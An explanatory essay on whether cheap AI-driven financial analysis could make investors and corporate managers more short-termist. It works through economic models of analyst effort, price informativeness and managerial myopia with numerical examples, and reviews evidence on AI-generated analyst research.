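# Could cheap AI analysis make firms and markets more short-termist?

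## What short-termism is and how cheap AI analysis might add to it

Short-termism, which economists also call managerial myopia, means giving up a company's long-run value for better results soon. Terry, writing about his 2014 working paper *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, finds a version of the complaint in Alfred Marshall, who in 1890 compared impatient people to children who eat the plums out of their pudding first. Today, critics mostly accuse managers of publicly traded companies of skimping on research or equipment to make the next quarterly results look good. How often this happens is disputed, and Roe (2022) argues in a Project Syndicate essay that the charge lacks evidence.

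A newer worry is that outsiders' use of AI to analyze companies could add to short-termism. Machine learning and generative AI can now produce summaries, forecasts, valuations and whole reports at a small fraction of the cost of human work. If AI has lowered the cost of judging a company's next few quarters more than the cost of judging its next decade, investors may focus more on the near term, and managers may start to prioritize near-term results in response.

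### One project, two refusals

*Corporate Short-Termism*, a research review by Wiersema, Koo and colleagues (2025), defines short-termism as a leaning among managers towards near-term results that harms the company in the long run. Under this definition, a company that plans eighteen months ahead is not short-termist if doing so causes it no long-run harm.

A research project might cost 100 now and return 200 in year five. Investors discount the return because money that arrives later is worth less. At 8% a year, the 200 is worth 200 / 1.08⁵, or about 136, today. After subtracting the cost of 100, the project is worth about 36 to the owners, leaving tax aside.

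In this year's accounts, however, profit falls by the full 100 at once and the balance sheet shows no asset in return, because US accounting rules treat research as a cost of the year in which the company spends the money. KPMG's *Research and development* (2025) sets out this guidance, which dates from 1974. A machine with the same price and a five-year life would reduce profit by only about 20 a year. Under the IFRS Foundation's *IAS 38 Intangible Assets* (2026), research is also an immediate expense, but companies record development spending as an asset if it meets certain criteria. The US treatment looks likely to stay for a while. Bloomberg Tax's *Tech Innovation Accounting Project Tabled for Now by US Board* (2026) reports that the US standard-setter voted in May 2026 against adding a project on research accounting to its agenda, though Deloitte's *FASB Holds May 13 Meeting* records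 no decision and describes continuing staff research.

A manager who turns the project down to protect this year's profit is being short-termist, and the decision costs the owners 36. If the 200 arrived in year ten instead, it would be worth about 93 today, the project would lose about 7, and the manager would be right to refuse. Either refusal cuts the research budget by 100, so a fall in research spending is weak evidence of short-termism unless something is known about the value of the dropped projects. The discount rate also matters, since above about 15% a year even the five-year version is not worth doing.

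### When a short horizon is efficient

Owners sometimes have good reasons to prefer projects that pay off sooner. Richard Thakor, in *Paper Spotlight*, describes a model in which managers prefer long projects because talented managers can extract more pay from them. The company may then steer its managers to a short project even though the long one is worth more. *A Theory of Efficient Short-Termism* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) similarly concludes that some short-termism benefits shareholders because it reduces agency costs, the losses that arise when managers' interests differ from owners'.

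Hackbarth, Rivera and Wong, in a VoxEU column on their 2018 paper, trace short-termism to debt. Shareholders keep all of the cash that comes in soon but share the gains from later growth with the company's lenders, so they want somewhat more short-term effort than would be best for the company as a whole. In the model, distorted policies reduce the company's value by about 1% in total, with up to half of that due to short-termism, and the lenders bear the loss. The loss grows when impatient investors take control. Each extra percentage point on those investors' discount rate lowers the value of the whole company by roughly 2.5%. A horizon that is "efficient" for shareholders can therefore still reduce the company's total value.

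Short-horizon investors do not always make companies short-termist. *Adapting to Radical Change* reports that after shocks to an industry, companies with more short-term institutional investors had smaller drops in sales and investment than similar companies with fewer such investors, and did better in the long run.

Some harm has little to do with time horizons. Roe points out that a polluting company keeps the profit while other people bear most of the cost, whether the profit comes this year or in twenty years. More patient shareholders would therefore not change who bears the cost.

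### Who earns what, and for what

Much of managers' pay depends on profits and the share price. Terry found that when large US companies just missed analysts' profit forecasts, their managers received around 7% less in total pay. Shareholders elect the board of directors, which hires the chief executive and sets managers' pay. According to Brink News' *Taking the Long View of 'Short-termism'*, US directors in three successive annual surveys defined "long-term" in executive pay plans as three years or less. A three-year plan would capture the whole cost of the example project and none of its return. Boards may still want near-term targets because, as Terry notes, these can keep managers working hard and stop them from expanding the company for their own benefit, so that shareholders gain even if society as a whole loses.

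Analysts at banks and brokers publish forecasts of company profits, and their employers pay them for research that clients value. Data firms average the forecasts into a "consensus", and investors compare each quarter's result with it. Share prices fall more when profits miss the consensus than they rise when profits beat it. Kenan Institute (2024) cites five-year averages of a 2.3% fall and a 1% rise.

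Mutual funds typically charge savers a percentage of the money they manage, so good recent returns raise their income by attracting more savers. Huang and You (2026), in *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment*, explain why this incentive favours near-term information. A fund that knows something about next quarter's earnings can buy before the announcement and take its profit soon after, but a fund with an equally good insight into earnings two years away must hold the shares through two years of unrelated shocks.

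### What cheap AI analysis can produce in late 2026

AI analysis is already cheap enough to be routine. In *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI agents write 1,440 analyst-style memos, each on one company's quarter, at an estimated cost of between 4 cents and $1.51 a memo. Official filings contradicted fewer than 2% of the individual claims, but 37% to 41% of the memos contained at least one such error. On analyst research tasks in Vals AI's *Finance Agent* benchmark, the best model on 19 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 69% at $4.83 a task, while Meta's Muse Ember scored 64% at 6 cents. AI forecasting has also improved quickly. In April, *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) found that four leading AI research agents were less accurate than professional analysts at forecasting revenue and earnings. By November, the start-up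 Samaya's forecasts were closer to the actual results than the Wall Street consensus for 40 of 50 large companies, in a trial that Roberts (2026) ran for Fortune magazine over a single earnings season and described in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*. Such tools are also in ordinary use. FactSet, a financial data firm, gave its subscribers a generative AI platform at no extra charge in December 2023, as *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025) describes. By July 2026 large US banks were giving AI agents jobs in their operations, according to Almazora (2026) in *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*. Samaya's forecasts and the memos covered only a single quarter, and the memo prompt excluded valuations and price targets.

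### Four links, each of which can fail

The claim that all this adds to short-termism is a chain of four links.

**AI lowers the cost of near-term information more than that of long-term information.** Frésard, Dessaint and Foucault (2020), in *Does Alternative Data Improve Financial Forecasting?*, start from the same hypothesis about alternative data, meaning information from outside company accounts, such as card payments or satellite images. Huang and You give a reason to expect it of AI. Learning algorithms need many past cases with known outcomes, and forty years of one company's history contain 160 quarters but only four separate decades. Distant forecasts also depend on judgements about management quality and competition. But Huang and You's data run from 2010 to 2023, so most of them predate the spread of generative AI, and a language model can read patents and decades of old filings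 as cheaply as it reads a quarterly report. If this improves long-range judgement enough, this step in the argument that cheap AI analysis adds to short-termism fails.

**Analysts and funds might shift their attention to the near term.** Frésard and colleagues expect effort on long-term information to fall if short-term and long-term forecasting are distinct tasks. They call the resulting pattern of better short-term forecasts and worse long-term ones the horizon effect. But the time AI saves on near-term work could just as well go to the long term. An analyst who used to spend two days on a quarterly note might spend one of them on forecasts for year five, or might cover more companies. Funds also have an incentive to seek quick profits, which would apply even if AI improved forecasts equally at every horizon.

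**Share prices come to reflect the near term more and the distant future less.** The harm comes from the second change, since nobody would lose if prices only became more accurate about the near term. But that change may not happen. When most funds ignore year five, the few that study it can buy undervalued shares, and their buying pushes the price back towards the right level. Such investors exist. *Who Are the Short‐Termists?* (Jiang, 2018) reports that the average holding period for US shares fell from about ten years in the mid-1970s to three or four months, yet long-term investors grew remarkably over the same decades.

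**Managers respond by changing investment, research and governance.** If investors see the 100 that the example project costs but credit only half of the 136 that its payoff is worth today, the company's market value drops by 32 when the manager approves the project. A manager who cares only about today's price will approve it only if investors credit at least 73% of the payoff. A manager who cannot sell shares before year six has much less reason to care about the drop. Managers may also respond by investing more. In the theory behind a Toulouse School of Economics (2023) seminar, managers under-invest most when investors' information covers a different horizon from the project's cash flows, so better near-term information should lead companies with short projects to invest more. Governance is harder to price than research. Kenan Institute observes that much spending on avoiding risks costs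 money now and may never show a visible return, which makes it easy to cut.

Even if every link in the chain holds, nobody need be acting foolishly. Huang and You use "short-termism" to mean a rational shift of effort by funds, and they explicitly distinguish it from myopia. A fund can be right to study next quarter, and the company can still end up forgoing a project worth 36.

### How researchers test the links

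Price informativeness measures how well today's share price predicts a company's later earnings. Researchers compare many companies in the same year and check whether those with high prices relative to their assets went on to earn more, testing separately for earnings one, three and five years later. If investors understand research projects like the one above, a company that has just begun one should have a higher price than its current profit alone would justify, and its earnings in year five should be high enough to support that price. How well prices predict the more distant years matters most for where capital goes. socialscience.international's *Does Artificial Intelligence Make Financial Markets More Informative?* gives the example of climate risk, where the accuracy of prices determines how fast markets move money out of exposed industries.

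Tobin's Q is a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. A company with a market value of 150 and book assets of 100 has a Q of 1.5, which suggests that investors value the business at more than its assets cost. Investment-Q sensitivity is how strongly investment follows Q, and economists use it as an indirect sign that managers learn from the share price. It is indirect because good news can raise the price and investment together without any learning, and because research-heavy US companies tend to have a high Q simply from not recording research as an asset. A lower sensitivity means that a company's investment tracks the price less closely, which does not show that the company invests too little.

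Both measures can move for reasons unrelated to AI, so researchers use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. If funds that adopt AI go from replacing 60% of their portfolio a year to 80%, while similar funds without AI go from 60% to 65%, the estimated effect is 20 minus 5, or 15 percentage points. This estimate is right only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. To make that more plausible, Huang and You pair each adopting fund with a non-adopter that had a similar size, age, turnover and number of holdings in the quarter before adoption. Matching doesn't rule out the possibility that a fund had already decided to trade faster and hired AI specialists for that purpose.

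Instrumental variables are meant for that problem. The researcher looks for a factor that makes adoption more likely but affects the outcome in no other way, then uses only the part of adoption that this factor predicts. Huang and You use a fund's distance from AI hubs and its exposure to AI talent. The weak point is the assumption that these factors affect trading only through AI adoption. Managers who work near an AI hub may know technology companies better, which could change their trading whether or not they use AI. Huang and You checked that neither factor predicted how funds' trades related to later earnings in the years when AI adoption was still rare. That helps, but it cannot rule out another effect that began later.

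## Models of forecasters: cheaper short-term information and weaker long-term forecasts

Economists usually expect that when information gets cheaper, people acquire more of it and prices become more accurate. The classic model is in Grossman and Stiglitz's *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Each trader can pay a fixed cost to learn something about the return on a risky asset. Traders who don't pay can infer part of this information from the price, because informed traders' buying and selling moves it. They can't infer all of it, because random changes in the asset's supply also move the price. Traders switch between the two groups until paying for information leaves them no better off than watching the price. If the cost falls, more traders pay, and the price tracks the asset's true value more closely.

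In Verrecchia's 1982 model, traders choose how precise their information is. According to Dugast and Foucault's summary in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2017), prices in the model become more informative when either rough or precise information gets cheaper.

Neither model separates near-term from distant earnings, so neither can produce the horizon effect, in which better short-term forecasts come with worse long-term ones.

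### Two tasks that compete for effort

Frésard and colleagues derive the horizon effect from a model of one analyst and one company. The company has short-term earnings and long-term earnings, with the relation

long-term earnings = β × short-term earnings + a separate growth component.

The β term stands for the existing business. If β is 0.5, an extra dollar of short-term earnings raises expected long-term earnings by 50 cents. The growth component comes from new opportunities, and short-term earnings don't help predict it.

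The analyst therefore has two tasks. Studying the existing business improves her short-term forecast and, through β, her long-term one. Studying the growth opportunities improves only the long-term forecast. More effort on either task gives her a less noisy signal, and her reward falls with the squared error of each forecast. Analysts publish far fewer long-term forecasts than short-term ones, but Frésard and colleagues argue that they still need good long-term forecasts for their price targets and recommendations, and that more accurate analysts have better careers.

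Her effort has a cost with four parts:

cost = C₀ + a × (short-term effort)² + b × (long-term effort)² + c × (short-term effort) × (long-term effort).

C₀ is the fixed cost of getting to know the company. The a and b terms make each task harder the more of it she does. The last term is the multitasking cost, the extra cost of working on one forecasting task when she also works on the other. Frésard and colleagues suggest it could come from limited human attention.

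They then suppose that alternative data lowers a and leaves b unchanged, because it is mostly informative about upcoming results. In *Alternative Data and Forecasting Horizon*, a 2022 presentation of the same research, Foucault counts 26 academic studies that used alternative data to predict sales, earnings or share returns, and none found predictive power beyond one year. This supports the assumption reasonably well for alternative data, but is little evidence about language models.

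When a falls, the analyst does more short-term work. Because of the multitasking cost, this makes each further unit of long-term work harder, so she does less of it. Her short-term forecast always improves, but whether her long-term forecast gets worse depends on the sizes of β and c.

### A worked example

A simplified version shows how the pieces interact. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from data. Call the two efforts s and l, and let each unit of either bring a benefit of 1. The cost is (a·s² + b·l²)/2 + 0.5·s·l. The analyst adds effort to each task until one more unit would cost as much as it brings, which gives two equations:

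a·s + 0.5·l = 1 and b·l + 0.5·s = 1.

| Case | a | b | Short-term effort s | Long-term effort l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Short-term work gets cheaper | 1 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Long-term work also gets somewhat cheaper | 1 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Both get equally cheap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When only the short-term cost falls, the analyst more than doubles her short-term effort and cuts her long-term effort by over a quarter. This is the right choice for her, as her benefit minus her cost rises from 0.40 to 0.57. She cuts her long-term effort only because she does more short-term work. If her employer held her short-term effort at 0.40, her long-term effort would also stay at 0.40 under the second equation, however far the short-term cost fell.

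Her long-term forecast may not get worse when she puts less effort into it, because what she learns about the existing business can help with both forecasts. Suppose that a share r of her short-term effort also helps the long-term forecast, so that its quality is l + r·s. (The benefit of 1 per unit of short-term effort then already includes this help.) When a falls from 2 to 1, s rises by about 0.46 and l falls by about 0.11, so the long-term forecast worsens only if r is below about 0.25. Its quality drops from 0.44 to 0.37 if r is 0.1, but rises from 0.56 to 0.63 if r is 0.4.

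The cut-off of 0.25 is the multitasking coefficient divided by the long-term cost, 0.5/2. A higher multitasking cost raises it, and with no multitasking cost the long-term forecast could never get worse. In the full model, Frésard and colleagues likewise find that the long-term forecast gets worse only if the correlation between short-term and long-term earnings is low enough or the multitasking cost is high enough. Their model uses β² in place of r because the analyst minimises squared errors. If effort is equally productive in both tasks, a cut-off of 0.25 for r corresponds to a β of 0.5. The model therefore predicts worse long-term forecasts for companies whose present business is a poor guide to their future one. A drug developer with nothing yet on sale is a more likely example than a water utility.

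AI could also make each unit of short-term effort reveal more at the same cost. Frésard and colleagues find the same pattern in this case, though under a stricter limit on β. The stricter limit is to be expected, since an analyst who learns more about the existing business also learns more about the part of it that lasts.

In the model, one analyst's short-term forecasts improve while the long-term ones get worse, and the paper also reports this pattern in data on US analysts. The model does not directly cover share prices. A share price adds up expected cash flows at every horizon, so better forecasts of near cash flows and worse forecasts of distant ones could make it more accurate or less. Frésard and colleagues call the net effect ambiguous.

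### Quick, rough signals and slow, precise ones

Dugast and Foucault's model of prices, published in the Journal of Financial Economics in 2018, starts from the fact that separating information from noise takes time. After news about a company, sellers of information can offer a rough signal at once, such as a buy or sell recommendation that software derives from the wording of a company filing. A precise signal comes later, after someone has studied the accounts, and shows whether the rough one was genuine or just noise.

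A share in the model is worth either 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its price starts at 0.5. Suppose that rough signals are genuine 75% of the time and noise otherwise, and that one of them is positive. Traders who see it value the share at 0.875. If few traders buy the rough signal, their orders are hard to distinguish from everyone else's, and the price is likely to stay at 0.5. A trader who then gets the precise signal learns whether the rough one was genuine. If it was, the trader can buy a share worth 1 for 0.5, and if it was noise, the trader has no reason to trade. The average gain from the precise signal is 0.75 × 0.5, or about 0.38.

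When rough signals become cheap and many traders use them, the price is more likely to jump to 0.875 before the precise signal arrives. If it does, a trader who finds that the rough signal was genuine gains only 0.125, while one who finds that it was noise can now gain 0.375 by selling a share worth 0.5 for 0.875. The average gain is 0.75 × 0.125 + 0.25 × 0.375, or about 0.19. Careful analysis has lost half its value, even before allowing for the effect of careful traders' own orders on the price.

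The result reverses if the rough signals are unreliable enough. If they are genuine only 25% of the time, the same calculation gives an average gain of about 0.13 when the price has not moved and 0.19 when it has, because there are more mistakes to correct. After allowing for competition between traders and for the sellers' costs, Dugast and Foucault find that cheaper rough signals always reduce demand for precise ones if the rough signals' reliability is above about 0.29. Below that level, demand for precise signals can rise or fall.

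In one of their numerical examples, with a reliability of 0.75, demand for the precise signal shrinks as the rough one gets cheaper, then drops abruptly to zero because the remaining buyers can no longer cover the cost of producing it. The early price becomes more accurate as rough signals get cheaper, but the later price becomes less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, the later price's accuracy is 0.17 when rough signals are so expensive that nobody buys them and 0.14 when they are free.

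Better AI would presumably make rough signals more reliable as well as cheaper. By the same arithmetic, careful analysis loses 80% of its value once the price reflects a rough signal with a reliability of 0.9. But this loss matters less, because the more reliable signal leaves less error for careful analysis to correct.

In this model, "long run" refers to the time since the news arrived, and Dugast and Foucault suggest comparing prices a day after an announcement with prices a week after it. Frésard and colleagues mean the time until the earnings arrive. A less accurate price a week after an announcement is not the same as a poor forecast for year five. The two are linked because distant forecasts also require careful study of a company, and the model describes how such study can become unprofitable even though its cost has not changed.

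### Why near-term information pays better

A trader who is right about a company still has to wait for the price to reflect it, and waiting is expensive. Shleifer and Vishny (1990), in *Equilibrium Short Horizons of Investors and Firms*, observe that exploiting a mispricing costs less when the asset cannot stay mispriced for long. Dow, Han and Sangiorgi (2024), in *The short-termism trap*, list several reasons why waiting is expensive. Investors may have to show good results soon or sell early. If a trade moves against them at first, they may face margin calls, which are demands from a lender for more cash. They also pay to hold the position and cannot use that capital elsewhere in the meantime.

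The last of these costs can be large. One insight might yield a 5% gain within three months, and another the same gain after two years. A fund that found a new three-month opportunity of this kind every quarter would earn 1.05⁸ − 1, or about 48%, over the two years. The two-year trade would earn 5%. If the fund had borrowed the money at 6% a year, the two-year trade would lose money even though the insight was correct.

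Waiting also exposes the fund to the unrelated shocks that Huang and You point to. Dugast and Foucault describe a 1996 model by Holden and Subrahmanyam in which investors choose between information that will become public soon and information that will become public later. The more investors dislike risk, the more of them choose the information that will become public soon.

These costs fall on funds, but they also affect analysts at banks and brokers if funds will pay more for near-term research. In the worked example, suppose a unit of long-term effort pays the analyst only 0.6, while a unit of short-term effort still pays 1. With a = b = 2, short-term effort is 0.45 and long-term effort is 0.19. If AI then halves both a and b, short-term effort rises to 0.93 and long-term effort falls to 0.13. The analyst shifts towards the near term even though AI makes both tasks easier by the same proportion,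 because the multitasking cost reduces effort more on the task that pays less.

This result is fragile. It disappears if AI also halves the multitasking cost, because both efforts then double. It also requires long-term effort to be worth less than two-thirds as much as short-term effort. And short-term effort grows so much that the long-term forecast would improve if more than about a ninth of that effort carried over to it. Still, the result means that an AI model equally good at every horizon would not necessarily lead to equal attention to every horizon.

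### What would reverse the prediction

The simplest way to avoid weaker long-term forecasts is for AI to make long-term work cheaper as well. In the table, a 25% fall in the long-term cost is enough to offset a 50% fall in the short-term cost. The fall needed depends on the multitasking cost: with a multitasking coefficient of 0.75 instead of 0.5, the long-term cost would have to fall by 37.5%. Tests of the AI models themselves are needed to show whether AI has cut the cost of good long-term forecasts by close to that much. Similarly, in Dugast and Foucault's model, cheaper precise signals raise demand for careful analysis and make later prices more accurate without making early prices less accurate.

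Dugast and Foucault's later paper, *Equilibrium Data Mining and Data Abundance* (2021, published in the Journal of Finance in 2025), separates the effects of more computing power and more data, both of which AI brings. In the model, traders search for signals by trial and error and stop when they find one that is good enough. More computing power makes each trial cheaper, so they hold out for better signals, but more data can make them settle for worse ones, partly because it takes more trials to find a signal that works. Faster AI search tools and more AI-generated data could therefore have opposite effects on the quality of research.

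AI could also lower the multitasking cost, since short-term work that a machine does on its own may take little of the analyst's attention. In the worked example, with a = 1 and b = 2, the multitasking coefficient would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.22 to bring long-term effort back to 0.40. If it fell to zero, long-term effort would rise to 0.50, more than before AI arrived. But the analyst still has to check what the machine produces, and checking a hundred AI memos a week could take more of her attention than writing ten used to.

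Her employer could instead give the two tasks to two people. Frésard and colleagues show that this isn't worthwhile if the fixed cost of understanding the company is high enough, because both people have to bear it. Managing and coordinating two people can also be costly. In the worked example, splitting the tasks is worth 0.10 before short-term work gets cheaper and 0.18 afterwards. An employer facing a fixed cost of 0.15 per analyst would use one analyst at first and two later, and long-term effort would rise from 0.40 to 0.50. Cheap short-term information makes specialisation more attractive, and AI may strengthen that effect by lowering the fixed cost, since AI summaries are good for getting to know an unfamiliar company.

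Whole investment firms can specialise as well. *On the Effects of Restricting Short-Term Investment* (Crouzet, Dew-Becker and Nathanson, 2019) models investors who start out identical and choose which horizons to study and trade at. Banning short-term investment makes prices less informative about short-run changes but no less informative about long-run ones. This is because investors gather information at each horizon until more isn't worth its cost, and that decision doesn't depend on what happens at other horizons. By the same logic, cheaper short-term information would not make prices less informative about the long run, but it would hurt long-term investors, because short-term investors would take some of their trading opportunities.

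The contrast with the two-task model depends on whether research capacity can grow. Crouzet and colleagues assume that an investment firm can hire as many analysts as it wants at a given wage. They note that the alternative is a firm with a fixed number of analysts, which would have to take analysts off other work to do more near-term research. AI agents look more like extra hires than a fixed staff, at least for work they do well, because a firm can run any number of them. It is much harder to add people who can judge a research programme ten years out.

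Crouzet and colleagues also assume that all trading happens on a single date, which leaves out the risk of having to sell early. Dow and colleagues include that risk. In their model, specialisation requires a minimum number of patient investors. Above that number, companies split into two groups, with short projects attracting short-term investors and long projects attracting long-term ones. Below it, patient investors have no effect on how short-term companies' projects are.

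## Models of managers: when investors' near-term information changes long-term investment

When investors study a company's next quarter more closely, the company acts differently only if its managers care how investors react. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who care about the share price and sacrifice long-run value even though investors are right on average. Economists had long doubted that caring about the share price could do harm, reasoning that if investors cannot be systematically fooled, a manager who wants a high share price should maximise long-run value.

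### Inflated earnings that fool nobody

Earnings in the model have a lasting part, which drifts over time, and a temporary part, which disappears after one period. Nobody sees the two parts separately, so investors use each new earnings figure to update their estimate of the lasting part. Managers can raise today's earnings by "borrowing" from the next period's, which means skipping investments that return more than shareholders require. Investors cannot see how much managers borrow. They can easily spot a new factory, but in the accounts, extra staff time for customers looks like higher running costs, and low prices meant to win market share look like weak sales.

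Managers care about today's price because they will sell some of their shares soon, because a takeover might force them to sell, or because the company may need to issue new shares.

A simplified version with illustrative numbers shows why managers borrow earnings even though investors expect it. A manager gives equal weight to the share price and the company's true value. Borrowing b units of earnings raises the price by k × b, where k is the strength of investors' reaction, and lowers true value by b²/2. Slightly more borrowing raises the price by k and lowers true value by b per extra unit, so the manager stops at b = k. If k is 0.5, the manager borrows 0.5 and the company loses 0.125 in true value.

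Investors who expect this mark the price down by 0.25 for the inflation and another 0.125 for the damage. The table shows each case relative to a company where nobody borrows or expects borrowing.

| Borrowing investors expect | Actual borrowing | Share price | True value | Manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 | +0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.375 | 0 | −0.375 |
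| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 | −0.125 | −0.25 |

The manager gains 0.125 by borrowing, whatever investors expect. Investors know this, so the last row is the outcome. The price is exactly right, but the manager and the shareholders are worse off than in the first row. A promise not to borrow would not help, because investors could not check it. Stein compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player makes the best choice for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

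### Which way AI would push

The loss in this example is k²/2, so it grows with the square of investors' reaction, k. If AI raised k from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss would rise from 0.125 to 0.32, and if AI instead lowered k to 0.2, the loss would fall to 0.02.

AI could plausibly make managers more or less short-termist. It could make them more so by filtering one-off items out of earnings, because investors react more strongly to earnings that are a better guide to the future. In Stein's full model, if shareholders require 8% a year, managers sell 5% of their shares each year, and investors raise their forecast for every later year by 20 cents for each extra dollar earned today, managers turn down any one-year investment that investors can't see and that returns less than about 28%. The 20-cent reaction is correct when lasting changes in earnings have a twentieth of the variance of temporary ones.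 If investors used AI to filter out nine-tenths of the temporary variance, but managers could still inflate the filtered earnings, the correct reaction would be 50 cents and the minimum return would rise to about 49%.

The pressure on managers falls if investors get evidence about the lasting part of earnings from a source that managers cannot easily manipulate, such as staff turnover or customers' reviews of a product's reliability, because investors then rely less on current earnings. AI might also help investors detect the borrowing, and the model depends on their not being able to see it. It is less clear that card-payment data would help, since a company can raise its card sales for a month by offering discounts.

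Stein's model also weakens two common arguments that the stock market does not make managers short-termist. The first is that share prices tend to rise when companies announce more investment, as a 1985 study by McConnell and Muscarella found outside the oil industry. But short-termism could itself strengthen this reaction, because a new project is better news if managers accept only those that return at least 28% than if they accept anything above 8%. The second is that investors pay high prices for young companies that invest heavily and make losses, such as the biotechnology firm Genentech in the 1980s. But these companies' current earnings reveal little about their future, so their managers have little reason to inflate them. Managers of mature companies feel more pressure because their earnings reveal more.

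The history of Analog Devices, a chip maker, suggests that pressure to report high earnings can reduce long-term investment. The company financed small technology firms whose running losses stayed out of its income statement until accounting rules changed in 1985. Its spending on these ventures fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986. But its own research, which had always reduced its reported profit, kept growing throughout, so this pressure was clearly not the only influence on its decisions.

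### Results that investors can measure and results they cannot

In Stein's model, managers take the quality of investors' information as given. Edmans, Heinle and Huang (2016), in *The Real Costs of Financial Efficiency When Some Information Is Soft*, ask what happens when it improves. They distinguish hard information, such as earnings, which a company can publish and others can verify, from soft information, such as customer loyalty or staff skill, which others cannot verify.

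In the model, a company is of either high or low quality. A high-quality company can make an intangible investment that raises its long-run value but makes low earnings more likely this year. A low-quality company always has low earnings. An investor who sees low earnings therefore cannot tell a high-quality company that is investing from a low-quality one, and the share price falls. The more precise the published earnings, the more likely investors are to see the low figure.

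To illustrate the effect with the model's equations, suppose that full investment would add as much value as the gap between the two types of company before any investment, and that the manager of a high-quality company cares twice as much about the share price as about long-run value. Let precision be the chance that the published figure shows true earnings rather than something uninformative. The manager invests fully if precision is 50% or lower. At 75% he makes about 56% of the possible investment, and at 100% only 41%. Prices are more accurate overall at 100% than at lower precision, but the company is worth less.

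More precise earnings do not reduce investment if the manager cares less about the price or has better projects. The manager in this example would invest fully at any precision if they gave price and value equal weight. In the model, better information therefore reduces investment only at companies whose projects are not good enough to outweigh the price risk.

The effect on investment depends on which kind of information improves. If investors could observe the company's long-run value directly, the manager would invest fully, because the price would reward the investment at once. In Edmans's 2009 model, large shareholders study a company's long-run value and trade on what they learn, which encourages investment. Investors can gather soft information if they are willing to pay to check it. AI that lowered the cost of checking would therefore tend to encourage long-term investment, while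 AI that only sharpened estimates of this year's earnings would tend to discourage it. Alternative data looks closer to the second kind, since it mostly helps to predict upcoming results. Research spending is a harder case, because investors can see the amount in the accounts but not how good the projects are. To encourage that spending, AI would have to help investors judge the projects' quality.

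Companies might want to protect themselves by publishing vaguer earnings, and Google declined to give earnings forecasts when it went public in 2004. But when earnings are vague, investors who may have to sell at short notice fear losing money to better-informed traders, so they demand a larger stake for their money. It is also hard for companies to stay vague. A manager who invested and still had high earnings would want to publish them precisely, so investors would read any vague report as a sign of low earnings. Edmans and colleagues conclude that a government limit on disclosure could help. Cheap AI analysis would weaken such a limit, since outsiders could estimate the earnings without the company's help.

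### Figures that arrive more often

Investors may also get the same kind of figure sooner. *How Frequent Financial Reporting Causes Managerial Short-Termism* (Gigler, Kanodia and colleagues 2012, published in 2014) models a manager who can choose a quick project, a slow project or neither. The two projects cost the same. The slow one is worth more in total, but the quick one brings in more cash early. Investors see that the company has invested, but not in which project. Some current shareholders sell after the first period and the rest after the second. The manager does what is best for them, so the model has no conflict between managers and owners.

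If the company reports only after the second period, the manager always chooses the slow project, however many shareholders plan to sell early, because the first price cannot respond to results that nobody has seen. If the company also reports after the first period, a quick project raises the first price and lowers the second. As an invented example, suppose the quick project is 20 ahead at the first report and 60 behind at the second, and that the share price responds equally strongly to each unit of cash at both dates. The quick project is then better for current shareholders on average if more than 75% of them sell early, since 0.75 × 20 equals 0.25 × 60. If it were only 20 behind at the second report, the threshold would fall to 50%.

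This short-termism requires both impatient shareholders and investors who know less than the manager. Gigler and colleagues show that if investors could see everything the manager sees, including the choice of project, the manager would choose the slow project even if almost all shareholders sold early, because the first price would already include that project's later cash.

In the model, reports also deter managers from starting projects that they privately expect to fail, and more frequent reports deter more of these projects. Without any reports, investors would value every new project as an average one, which loses money, so the company would never invest. Frequent reporting is better if shareholders are patient, but if they are impatient, the gain from fewer bad projects must be weighed against the loss from choosing quick ones. A laboratory experiment, *Frequent Reporting and Short-Termism*,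 found more support for the cost than for the benefit, since frequent reporting modestly increased short-termism and did not reduce overinvestment.

Alternative data can have the same effect as an extra company report. If investors can estimate sales every week from card payments, a law that lets companies report twice a year does less to protect slow projects. But AI that could work out from job advertisements, patents and suppliers' contracts which project a company had chosen would move investors towards the fully informed case, in which the problem disappears. This would require a judgement about what the company is trying to build and what it will be worth, whereas the first use needs only a good estimate of current sales.

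Long-term pay for the manager would not solve this problem. Gigler and colleagues argue that current shareholders want future buyers to believe the manager favours slow projects, but then want the manager to choose a quick one before they sell. These shareholders would have a reason to undo any pay contract that prevented that choice.

### Competing for impatient investors

Dow and colleagues point out that in most models, short-termism is the best result owners can get when they cannot see everything managers do. In their own model, the harm comes from companies competing for informed investors. Each company's shareholders want an informative share price because they can tie the manager's pay to it and so get more effort for less money. Prices become informative when informed investors trade the shares. These investors have limited capital and may have to sell early, so they prefer companies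 whose projects pay off soon. A company can therefore attract them by shortening its projects, at the expense of other companies.

Their formula for investors' gains shows how this works. Suppose an informed investor has a 40% chance of having to sell early, every company has a project that always pays off late, and half of the time each company's share price reveals what informed investors know. If one company among many switches to a project with an even chance of paying off early, investors move to its shares until trading them is no more profitable than trading others. Its price is then informative about 63% of the time. If every company switches, none attracts more investors than before. Each price is again informative half of the time, but every company has a shorter and less valuable project.

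Dow and colleagues call this the short-termism trap. When investors are impatient enough, it can eliminate all the value companies get from having a share price, and some companies stay private instead. Giving managers longer horizons, for example by making them wait longer to sell their shares, can reduce the damage but not remove it, because the damage comes from investors' short horizons. All listed companies would gain if they could agree to choose longer projects, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

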